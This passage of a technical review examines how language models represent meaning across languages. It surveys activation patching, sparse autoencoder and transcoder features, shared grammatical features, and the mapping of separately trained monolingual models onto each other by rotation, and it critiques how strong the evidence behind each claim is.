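The original experiments used words for things that are easy to picture, such as books and lemons. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, states that claims about multilingual text in general would need further experiments. A model might use the same representation of BOOK across languages and still represent who did what to whom differently in each language.

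Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used whole sentences and newer models. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the prompt's last activation from the good run into the bad one. As a shuffled control, they copied in an activation from a good translation of a different sentence.

| Model | Number of layers | Patch switches the output to English | Patch carries content | Patch switches to a specific other language |
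|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 34 | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

In Gemma, at layer 16, activations from the right sentence and from the wrong one both raised the score against an English reference translation by 28.5 points out of 100, so the effect doesn't depend on the sentence's content.

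The evidence for content is weaker. When both runs already translated into English, an activation from the right sentence at layer 17 improved the score by only 1.8 points, while one from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. Most of the difference between them therefore came from the wrong sentence lowering the score.

A multiple-choice reading test gave a much larger effect. Patching from the same question in a language in which Gemma had answered correctly gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Patching from a different question left accuracy near chance. But the answers were the letters A to D in every language, so the patch could have carried just the letter "B" and nothing about the passage. This result therefore isn't good evidence that the model represents the passage similarly in both languages.

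The late switch to other languages should also be interpreted cautiously. Patching changed the output language in at most 12 percent of cases between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8 percent between Ukrainian and Russian. The patch changes only one token, and the prompt still names the original language, so the model can return to that language in later words. By layer 24, the activation may also contain the first word of the translation, and therefore its language. The results don't rule out that an instruction to use a particular language appears in an earlier layer, as it did with Italian in Llama 2.

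In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the attention heads that handle sentence translation. Attention heads are the separate units that make up each layer's attention. To find heads that identify the output language, they compared normal example translations with examples in a mixture of languages. To find heads that carry the instruction to preserve meaning, they used example translations that were in the right language but didn't match the original sentences.

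In Gemma-3 12B, the top 5 percent of heads for each job had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.13, so about 23 percent of each group also belonged to the other. Lasnier and colleagues are right to call the groups mostly disjoint, but two random groups of this size would share only about 5 percent of their heads, so the jobs are not fully independent.

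They then averaged the outputs of these heads over many example translations and added the averages to a model given a sentence but no instruction to translate it. Using about 1 percent of the heads for each function, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The averages for preserving meaning worked nearly as well for other language pairs.

These averages represent the task of preserving meaning. Because they come from many sentences, they don't contain the meaning of any one of them. The experiment supports the idea that the model represents task and language separately, but it doesn't extend the BOOK result to sentences. To extend it, one would need to average the activations for a sentence such as "The dog bit the man" over several languages, patch them into a prompt in another language, and check that the model doesn't write that the man bit the dog.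 Differences in word order would make this difficult.

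## Shared features and circuits across languages

An activation patch like the one that moved the concept of a book into a French–Chinese prompt replaces the whole activation, which encodes content, language, grammar and some information used to predict the next word. A successful patch therefore shows that something in the activation works across languages, but not what. To find out, researchers split activations into parts and check which parts a text and its translation share.

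### Splitting an activation into features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Bangachev and colleagues used to break activations into components. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, write the result for an activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. The last term is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. "Sparse" means that $f_i(x)$ is zero for nearly all features.

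There are several ways to limit the number of active features. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) uses an autoencoder that computes a score for every feature, keeps the 128 highest and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the scores and directions until the sum is as close as possible to the original activation. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, each activation has 3,072 numbers and the autoencoder has 12,288 features. Researchers work out what a feature means after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

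Suppose an autoencoder has features for tea, poison, English and Italian, all at right angles to each other, and splits two activations like this:

| Sentence | tea | poison | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tea was poisoned. | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Il tè era avvelenato. | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If $b$ and the error are zero, the cosine similarity is 25/29, or 0.86. The active features show how the two representations differ, which the cosine similarity doesn't, and we can also measure similarity by counting the features they share. Each sentence has three active features, two of which are active for both, so the shared fraction is 2/3, or 0.67. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

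Two random sets of 128 features out of 12,288 would have about 1 percent in common. But some features, such as one for full stops, may be active on almost any text, so unrelated texts can overlap much more. Their overlap therefore has to be the baseline, as with cosine similarity. The number of shared features also depends on the autoencoder. One might learn a single feature for tea, while another trained on the same model learns separate features for "tea" and "tè".

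### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. These features reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream, and each feature can contribute to the reproduced output of its own layer and all later ones. This lets the researchers calculate how much each feature raises or lowers others on a particular prompt. They then remove the connections that contribute little to the model's output and group related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about the circuit, or the chain of steps by which the model reaches its answer.

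In one study, researchers gave a language model prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". The circuits that produced the three answers were very similar. In each, features for smallness and for opposites, which respond to many languages, activated features for largeness. In parallel, other features tracked the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. These features determined the language of the answer.

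To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features in the model and activated another in its place.

| Part of the circuit | Features suppressed | Features activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | opposite | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | small | hot, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
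| Language | the prompt's language | another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are good evidence of a shared mechanism, because features taken from English prompts worked in French and Chinese. They also change much less of the activation than patching all of it does, which leaves fewer other explanations for the result. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt. That strength is unnatural, so the swap is better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of what they normally do. Still, the answer began to change at about four times the ordinary strength in all three languages, which suggests that the later layers process these features in much the same way in each.

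Twenty of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. So a feature can be active on a prompt without contributing much to the model's answer.

The features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the French or Chinese words, which relied more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This is consistent with the suggestion that the logit lens can favour English words even when the content is not specific to any language.

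The antonym circuit is a single, unusually clear example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even the antonym graph leaves out the part of the step from "small" to "large" that works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

### Whole paragraphs, and a smaller model

For a more general test, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. At each layer, they recorded every feature active anywhere in a paragraph, then calculated the intersection over union of these feature sets for each pair of languages. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

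Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

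Translations were also most similar in the middle layers when measured by cosine similarity and by nearest neighbours, so quite different measures give the same result. The effect of size fits the results for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, where larger models had lower information imbalance. But with only two models compared, the size effect could also come from differences in training, or from differences between their transcoders if one divides concepts more finely than the other.

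Recording which features are active anywhere in a paragraph also ignores how those features are combined, so the overlap is weak evidence of whether the model represents who did what to whom in the same way across translations.

### Plurals, tenses and genders

Besides content, translations usually preserve some grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is plural. Brinkmann and colleagues asked whether models represent these properties with the same features across 23 languages. They studied Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, built for these 23 languages.

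Brinkmann and colleagues first trained a separate probe for each property in each language, using sentences that linguists had annotated. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from an activation. The input to each probe was the sum of the layer 16 activations over all the tokens in a sentence. They then estimated how strongly each autoencoder feature influenced each probe, and kept the 32 most influential.

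For the same property in different languages, these sets overlapped by up to 50 percent (intersection over union), or about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Llama 3 and Aya had similar amounts of overlap for most properties, so training on a balanced mix of languages doesn't seem to be necessary for this overlap.

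Features that are active on every input can't explain most of this sharing across languages, because the multilingual features for different properties overlapped by only 13.9 percent on average. The overlap for singular and masculine was higher, at 40.6 percent, which makes sense because many languages mark number and gender in the same word, as French does in "il".

Zeroing all the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama 3 probes' accuracy to 61 percent, near chance. Zeroing only the most widely shared quarter of these reduced it to 64 percent. A small group of widely shared features therefore contains most of the information the probes use.

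To test whether the model uses the same information when it writes, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to an artificial value. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely changed the other properties. For some properties, though, one feature was often not enough, and some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

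The 50 percent figure may overstate the overlap because the researchers trained their autoencoders on mostly English text. An autoencoder trained on little Turkish is unlikely to learn features specific to Turkish, so it may represent Turkish sentences with features learned from English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders also reproduce activations in other languages well, which makes an overstatement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

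### Models with little or no English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided this problem by training their transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained the language models on these languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, depending on the model. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Another model of the same size was trained without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages.

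They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active only in German, 0.43 if it is equally active in two languages, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

The average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. That model can't be translating its input into English, so multilingual features can develop without a main language like English. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space an architectural property. Their experiments don't establish this, because training could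 produce the same space in networks of other designs, and their four-layer models had no peak in the middle.

English still had an influence. The overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent as the share of English in training increased. The overlap among the other languages was 89 percent.

The score doesn't use translations, and a feature for commas could get close to 1. So a high average in the middle layers is weaker evidence about meaning than the paragraph experiment, which compares translations with unrelated texts. Attribution graphs for individual prompts provide some support for shared meaning, because they also showed multilingual groups of features in the middle layers when the next word was a content word.

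Harrasse and colleagues traced the output language mainly to a few features in the last layers, some of which were active on more than half of the tokens in their language. When they switched off one language's features and switched on another's, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but making the correct word come first usually required further changes. This supports a division between shared content and language-specific output, although the language features alone don't fully control the answer.

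### Mathematical reasoning in five models

Bogdanov and Huang counted shared features in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and found far less consistency. Each model attempted 250 school mathematics problems in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese), writing out its reasoning. For each model, the researchers kept the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 202 for the larger Qwen model but only 60 for Llama. They then ran the written solutions through the model again and recorded its activations.

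The problems are translations of each other, but the model wrote each solution independently, so a German solution may take the steps in a different order from a French one. To reduce this mismatch, Bogdanov and Huang compared tokens at the same distance from the end of the reasoning.

They trained two autoencoders for each layer they studied. The first only had to reproduce activations. The second, the geometry-invariant autoencoder, also had to give similar features to activations from the same problem, whatever the language. For activation $i$, the extra penalty is

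$$L_i = -\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is ten times the cosine similarity between the features of activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem. Suppose there is one matching activation and ten from other problems. If all eleven have a cosine of 0.5 with activation $i$, the penalty is 2.40. If the match has 0.8 and the others 0.2, it falls to 0.02. Tokens from the same solution also count as matches, so the autoencoder can lower the penalty partly by making the tokens within one language more alike.

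This training changes only the autoencoder. The language model stays the same.

To test whether the shared features were interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang took an activation from, say, a German solution and one from the French solution to the same problem. They split both into features and, wherever a feature was active in both, replaced the German value with the French one. They left all the other features unchanged, along with the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. They then let the model continue and compared its probabilities for the next token at the end of the reasoning, $q$, with the original ones, $p$:

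$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

This value is 0 if the swap changes nothing and grows with the disruption. Dividing it by the number of swapped features gives the disruption per feature.

| Model | Shared fraction, first autoencoder | Shared fraction, second autoencoder | Average rise in CKA | Layers where the second autoencoder's swaps were less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
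| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |

The second autoencoder raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer. Swapping features also became less disruptive in both Qwen models, but in Gemma it became more disruptive at every layer despite the higher CKA. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, but swapping became less disruptive at fewer than half its layers. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that CKA can't replace a test of interchangeability.

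The fraction of shared features did not predict disruption any better. With the first autoencoder, disruption averaged 0.0138 per feature in layers where more than 60 percent of features were shared. These layers were almost all in Gemma. Disruption averaged 0.0124 in layers where less than 15 percent were shared, which were mostly in Llama and Phi.

Bogdanov and Huang used two controls to check that the effect of the swaps depended on the problem. Values from a different problem were more disruptive than values from the same problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffled values were more disruptive in 13 of 14. Some of the differences were small. With the first autoencoder in the larger Qwen model, for example, the disruption was 0.0088 for the same problem and 0.0114 for a different one. A third control swapped a solution's values with themselves, which necessarily had no effect.

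Many of the most consistently shared features responded to the punctuation just before or after an answer. At the end of a solution, the model is about to write the same number in every language. This may also be why CKA in four of the models peaked at 88 to 100 percent of their depth, while translations match best in the middle layers. The results are better evidence of how models finish an answer than of how they represent the mathematics.

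### How far the reasoning results can be trusted

This experiment computes CKA on autoencoder features, not on the model's own activations. It compares two sets of features for the same model, one of them trained to be similar across languages. The results show that this training can raise CKA without making the features more interchangeable. They leave open whether models with more similar activations across languages also have more interchangeable representations.

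The large differences between models are also uncertain because of how Bogdanov and Huang scaled the activations. They trained the autoencoders on activations rescaled so that every coordinate had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but they used the original activations in the main swapping test, which also produced the shared fractions. If the original activations have a large part in common, that part can determine which 128 features score highest, regardless of the text. Adding 100 to every coordinate in the example with the cat and the train caused the same problem.

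Gemma's results fit this explanation. Bogdanov and Huang report that about 90 percent of its features are shared even between different problems, so the high fraction can't be evidence of shared meaning. When they repeated the swaps with rescaled activations at six layers of the other models, a different autoencoder did better at three of them. Their table shows the second autoencoder doing better at four of the six layers before rescaling and five after, although they give the total as four both times. They accept that individual results for Llama and Phi depend on the scaling. Rescaling produced no valid swaps at the one Gemma layer they tried.

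Even the improvement in Qwen has another possible explanation. The second autoencoder reproduces activations less accurately, and the test never swaps the part that an autoencoder fails to reproduce, so an autoencoder that captures less may look less disruptive. In the smaller Qwen model, the second autoencoder's error was 3.2 times the first one's at layer 16 and 4.2 times at layer 19. Disruption fell by more than 90 percent at those two layers, but by less than half at layers 17 and 18.

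These problems weaken the ranking of the models, but the feature count is still a poor measure of similarity. At layer 20 of the smaller Qwen model, the shared fraction for the same solutions was 18 percent with one autoencoder and 45 percent with the other.

### Features that recur without having much effect

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested shared features one at a time. They looked for features that make a model start translating, using a method that Xinwei Wu and colleagues had developed for translation from English. Their search covered four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either Chinese or English. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features passed the selection in all four settings. (The equal numbers are a coincidence.)

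The researchers then doubled each feature's activity at the end of the prompt, or set it to zero, and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. If a feature starts translation, doubling its activity should raise the score, and setting its activity to zero should lower the score.

In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features did this in all four settings. Doubling it raised the COMET score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Nguyen and colleagues then tested this feature in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling it helped and removing it hurt in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling the corresponding feature had a statistically significant benefit in 19 combinations, and removing it did significant harm in 22.

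The feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all more than which words it chooses. When asked to translate English into Chinese, Gemma 2 normally failed to produce a Chinese translation 36 percent of the time, sometimes because it commented on the text instead. Doubling the feature lowered the failure rate to 22 percent, and removing the feature raised it to 53 percent. Doubling the feature had little effect on summarizing texts or finding names in them.

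*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shared signal without an autoencoder. The researchers averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that translate English words into one language, such as French, and added the result to the residual stream. This made the model rank correct translations higher in other languages too, including Hindi and Japanese. Depending on the model, 6 to 8 of the 10 most important heads were the same across target languages. All the translations were from English, so these experiments test the instruction to translate less broadly than the 23 combinations do.

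In Gemma 3, the contrast between the one effective feature and the other 21 is less sharp than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Six of the others also changed the score in the expected direction in all four settings, but by less. Removing another feature lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the translation feature did. Doubling that feature also lowered the score, so it doesn't simply turn translation on or off, but the model clearly depends on it in every setting. Nguyen and colleagues also changed only one feature at a time, and several weak features might have a larger effect together.

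In both models, most of the features that recurred across languages had small or inconsistent effects on translation, which supports their main point. The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar but milder mismatch between being active in a language and affecting the output there.

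## Separately trained models of single languages

Two models trained separately on different languages share no weights or vocabulary, whereas the features that Claude or Llama uses for several languages all belong to one network. If the two separate models still represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, the similarity has to come from the languages themselves or from what people write about in them. Such pairs are therefore the closest parallel to the unrelated image models.

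### Word embeddings and BERT

The first evidence came from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that usually appear around it. As Shijie Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) recount in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever noticed in 2013 that the embeddings of different languages had similar shapes. They used a bilingual dictionary to fit a map from one language's vectors to another's that placed each word near its translation. The map also worked for words outside the dictionary, which would be possible only if the two languages' vectors were arranged similarly.

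Later, one group started from a dictionary that contained only numerals, and others used no dictionary. Søgaard and colleagues (2018) objected that the shapes match less well than people had assumed, and the match seems worst for distantly related languages.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues asked whether the same holds for BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained separate BERT models on the English, French, German, Russian and Chinese Wikipedias. They used 10,000 translated sentences to fit a rotation from one model's sentence vectors to another's, then looked up translations of new sentences with it. They call the accuracy surprisingly good, though the best system at the time, which had learned from millions of translations, was over 95 percent accurate.

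They also tested whether one model's layers could work with another's activations. They ran a Chinese sentence through the lower layers of the Chinese model, rotated the result into the English model's coordinates, and passed it to layers trained only on English to find names or parse sentences. This worked fairly well, especially with activations from the middle layers. It usually worked less well than a single model trained on both languages.

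Sharing a model made little difference to similarity for distant languages. A single model trained on both English and French had noticeably higher CKA between the two languages than separate models did, but the gap was smaller for English and Chinese.

### Thirty-six pairs of languages

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, by Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, extends this work to models that generate text. Most of its experiments use Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on one of 350 languages. Zhou and colleagues used the models for English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, which make 36 pairs. Each model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text.

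They mostly pooled tokens with an average that gives later tokens more weight:

$$\bar h = \frac{\sum_t t\,h_t}{\sum_t t}$$

In a ten-token sentence, the last token counts ten times as much as the first. This weighting is a compromise between averaging all tokens equally and using only the last one. The table shows average CKA at the last layer for sentences from FLORES, a collection of professional translations.

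| What they compared | Translations | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, weighted average | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Sentences, plain average | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Individual words matched by software | 0.38 | 0.03 |

(The paper's list of individual pairs gives slightly different averages for the first row, 0.80 and 0.24, without explaining why. The gap is large either way.)

The Spanish and Hindi models scored 0.87 on Tatoeba, a second collection of translations, compared with 0.76 on FLORES. The Tatoeba result is weaker evidence of similarity, however, because the shuffled control also scored higher there, at 0.65 compared with 0.23 on FLORES. This is probably because Tatoeba contains few sentences in both languages.

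Related languages had more similar models. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, it fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew, with a rank correlation of −0.64. It was also higher when both models predicted text well. These correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest, because one unusual model affects the scores of all eight pairs that include its language. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share ancestors and borders, and Zhou and colleagues don't try to separate these influences.

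Similarity also rose with the amount of training text, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters and the others have more, so the step from 10 to 100 megabytes also increases model size. The other two steps change only the amount of text.

Within multilingual models, researchers have found that translations are usually most similar in the middle layers. Between the separate Goldfish models, however, CKA hardly changed from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues also compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, an English model of different origin, on the same English sentences, and found that CKA was lowest in the middle layers.

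All the Goldfish models have the same design, which could make them unusually compatible. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups: Pythia (English), Zh-Pythia (Chinese), Tucano (Portuguese), Bielik (Polish) and Minerva (Italian). Translations scored 0.71 on average, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

The paper describes these five models as strictly monolingual, but that is doubtful for two. Minerva's developers trained it on English as well as Italian. Bielik has the same design as Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, and appears to have started from its weights. Leaving both out makes little difference to the result. The three remaining pairs score between 0.69 and 0.84, with shuffled scores of 0.16 to 0.19.

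### Fitting a rotation

CKA shows that two sets of activations have a similar shape without giving a way to turn one into the other. For this, Zhou and colleagues used a Procrustes rotation, the same tool as in the BERT study. Let $X$ contain the English sentence vectors, one per row, and $Y$ the French ones in the same order. The task is to find the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings the English vectors as close as possible to the French ones:

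$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\ \lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ rules out stretching. The solution comes from the table $X^\top Y$, which records how strongly each English coordinate is associated with each French one. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $U\Sigma V^\top$. Dropping the stretch gives $W^\star = UV^\top$. In the earlier example, where the French points were the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, this method recovers the rotation exactly, so every English sentence is mapped onto its translation.

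Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation for each pair of Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. When mapping English to French, they counted a test as correct if the French vector with the highest cosine similarity to the rotated English vector came from the sentence's translation. They also tried an affine map, which can stretch, skew and shift the points as well as rotate them, and a small neural network, which can also bend the space.

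| Map | Correct translation found | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

These are averages over all the pairs at the last layer. The rotation was even more accurate in the middle layers. For English and Chinese, it found the right translation 97.7 percent of the time at layer 8, although Zhou and colleagues had added the training sentences to the list of candidates. Accuracy this high is more convincing than a high CKA, because cruder similarities, such as long sentences having long translations, would not be enough to identify one sentence among a thousand.

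The freer maps have a lower error but find fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the freer maps reduce the error by distorting the angles between sentences, which cosine similarity depends on, whereas a rotation preserves all of these angles.

For example, suppose that one coordinate has a variance of 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.5 between a sentence and its translation. Using the English value unchanged to predict the French one gives an average squared error of 1. Halving the English value first reduces the error to 0.75, so a map that minimizes error will halve it. But this moves every prediction towards the average, and therefore closer to French sentences that are near the average themselves. One of these can then be nearer to the prediction than the correct translation is.

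The rotation finds most translations, but it is far from exact. At layer 8, for four of the pairs that include English, the error left after rotation was 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target activations. For two vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.57 to 0.69. The translation is still usually the nearest candidate because the other sentences are even further away.

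Most of the error lies in directions along which the target model's activations vary little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may not use these directions much. But a direction with little variation can still affect the output, so testing this requires an intervention.

The two models are trained independently, but fitting the rotation between them requires translations. Earlier work on word embeddings suggests that translations may not always be necessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that converts vectors between text-embedding models with different designs and training data, without matched examples. The converted vectors have high cosine similarity to the second model's actual vectors. Zhou and colleagues did not try such a method on their single-language models.

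### From an English model to a German one

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether a German model could use activations from an English one. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and saved the activations at the end of "France". They then ran the German model on a prompt such as "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist" and replaced the activations at the end of "Italien" with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer up to the last. This follows the method that moved the concept of a book between prompts in Llama 2, with a rotation added. The two models have separate vocabularies, so the English model's activation can't simply contain the German model's output direction for "Paris".

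They used 30 countries and their capitals, which gives 870 combinations of a donor country (here France) and an original country (Italy). A patch counted as a success if it made the donor's capital more probable than it had been without the patch:

$$\log p_{\text{patched}}(\text{Paris}) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(\text{Paris}) > 0$$

By this standard, 85 percent of the rotated English activations succeeded in the German model. Patching in the German model's own activation for France succeeded 98 percent of the time, and patching in random vectors succeeded about 50 percent of the time. In the French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotated English activations succeeded at least 66 percent of the time. English activations without the rotation did worse than random vectors.

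Zhou and colleagues write that the patch "flips" the German model's prediction, but their score doesn't require this. It counts a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as a success even if the model still answers "Rom". It also can't tell whether the patch carried France or just the idea of a country, as these invented probabilities show:

| | Rom | Paris | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 60% | 1% | 1% |
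| Patch that carries "France" | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Patch that carries only "some country" | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Both patches count as successes. The two controls, random vectors and unrotated English activations, don't rule out the second kind, because neither is likely to represent "some country" in the German model. A better control would be the rotated activation for a third country, such as Spain. If the original patch carries information specific to France, it should raise the probability of "Paris" more than the Spain patch does.

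The affine map shows that the score can mislead in practice. Its patches raised the probability of both capitals, and often raised the original one more. Zhou and colleagues judged this to be an artefact and left the affine map out of their main results. They based this on a stricter score, which requires the donor's capital to rise more than the original, but they don't report the rotation's results on that score. A patch for "some country" could also pass the stricter test, since the probability of "Rom" falls while that of "Paris" rises.

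The 85 percent is also slightly flattering because, for each target language, Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer that gave the best results on the same facts. When they fixed it at layer 2 and tested other kinds of fact between English and German, they got these success rates:

| Fact | German model's own activation | Rotated English activation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
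| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Author of a work | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Composer of a work | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Inventor of an invention | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The 50 percent baseline evidently holds only for capitals. The 53.3 percent for continents is close to that baseline, but it is ten times the rate for random vectors, shown in the last column. The composer result is weak because it comes from 56 combinations of just eight works. The rotation beat random vectors for all seven kinds of fact, even though Zhou and colleagues fitted it on whole sentences and applied it here to a single word in the middle of a prompt. This is good evidence that the rotated activations contain something the German model can use, although we can't tell from the score how specific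 it is.

### Making the other model give the answer

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford's Hazy Research group, used a much stricter score to compare 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers replaced one model's activation at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" with another model's activation at "France", and counted a success only if the first model then wrote "Paris". An activation that carried only the information "some country" would rarely produce that answer.

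Their map is a rotation with one overall scale:

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

The map subtracts the first model's average activation $\mu_A$ from the activation $z_A$, applies the rotation $R$, multiplies by $s$ to match the spread of the second model's activations, and adds the second model's average $\mu_B$. If the two models' activations differ in width, $R$ also converts between the widths. Cheng and colleagues fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models got right, then used a second set of facts to choose the layers and a third to measure success. No subject appeared in more than one set, so the map couldn't succeed by memorizing subjects.

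Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41 percent, ranging from 34 to 46 percent. Replacing the activation with the second model's own activation for "France" succeeded 55 percent of the time. The controls, which included random rotations, never exceeded 2.2 percent. Models from the same family had no clear advantage. The best pair was GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, while transfers from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version succeeded only 37 percent of the time.

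Cheng and colleagues also found that freer maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, a linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights, was significantly worse for 11 of the 20 pairs and better for one. When its predictions were rescaled, it was worse for three and better for four. Rescaling can undo some of the shrinkage of predictions towards the average, so this result fits the idea that freer maps do badly largely because of that shrinkage.

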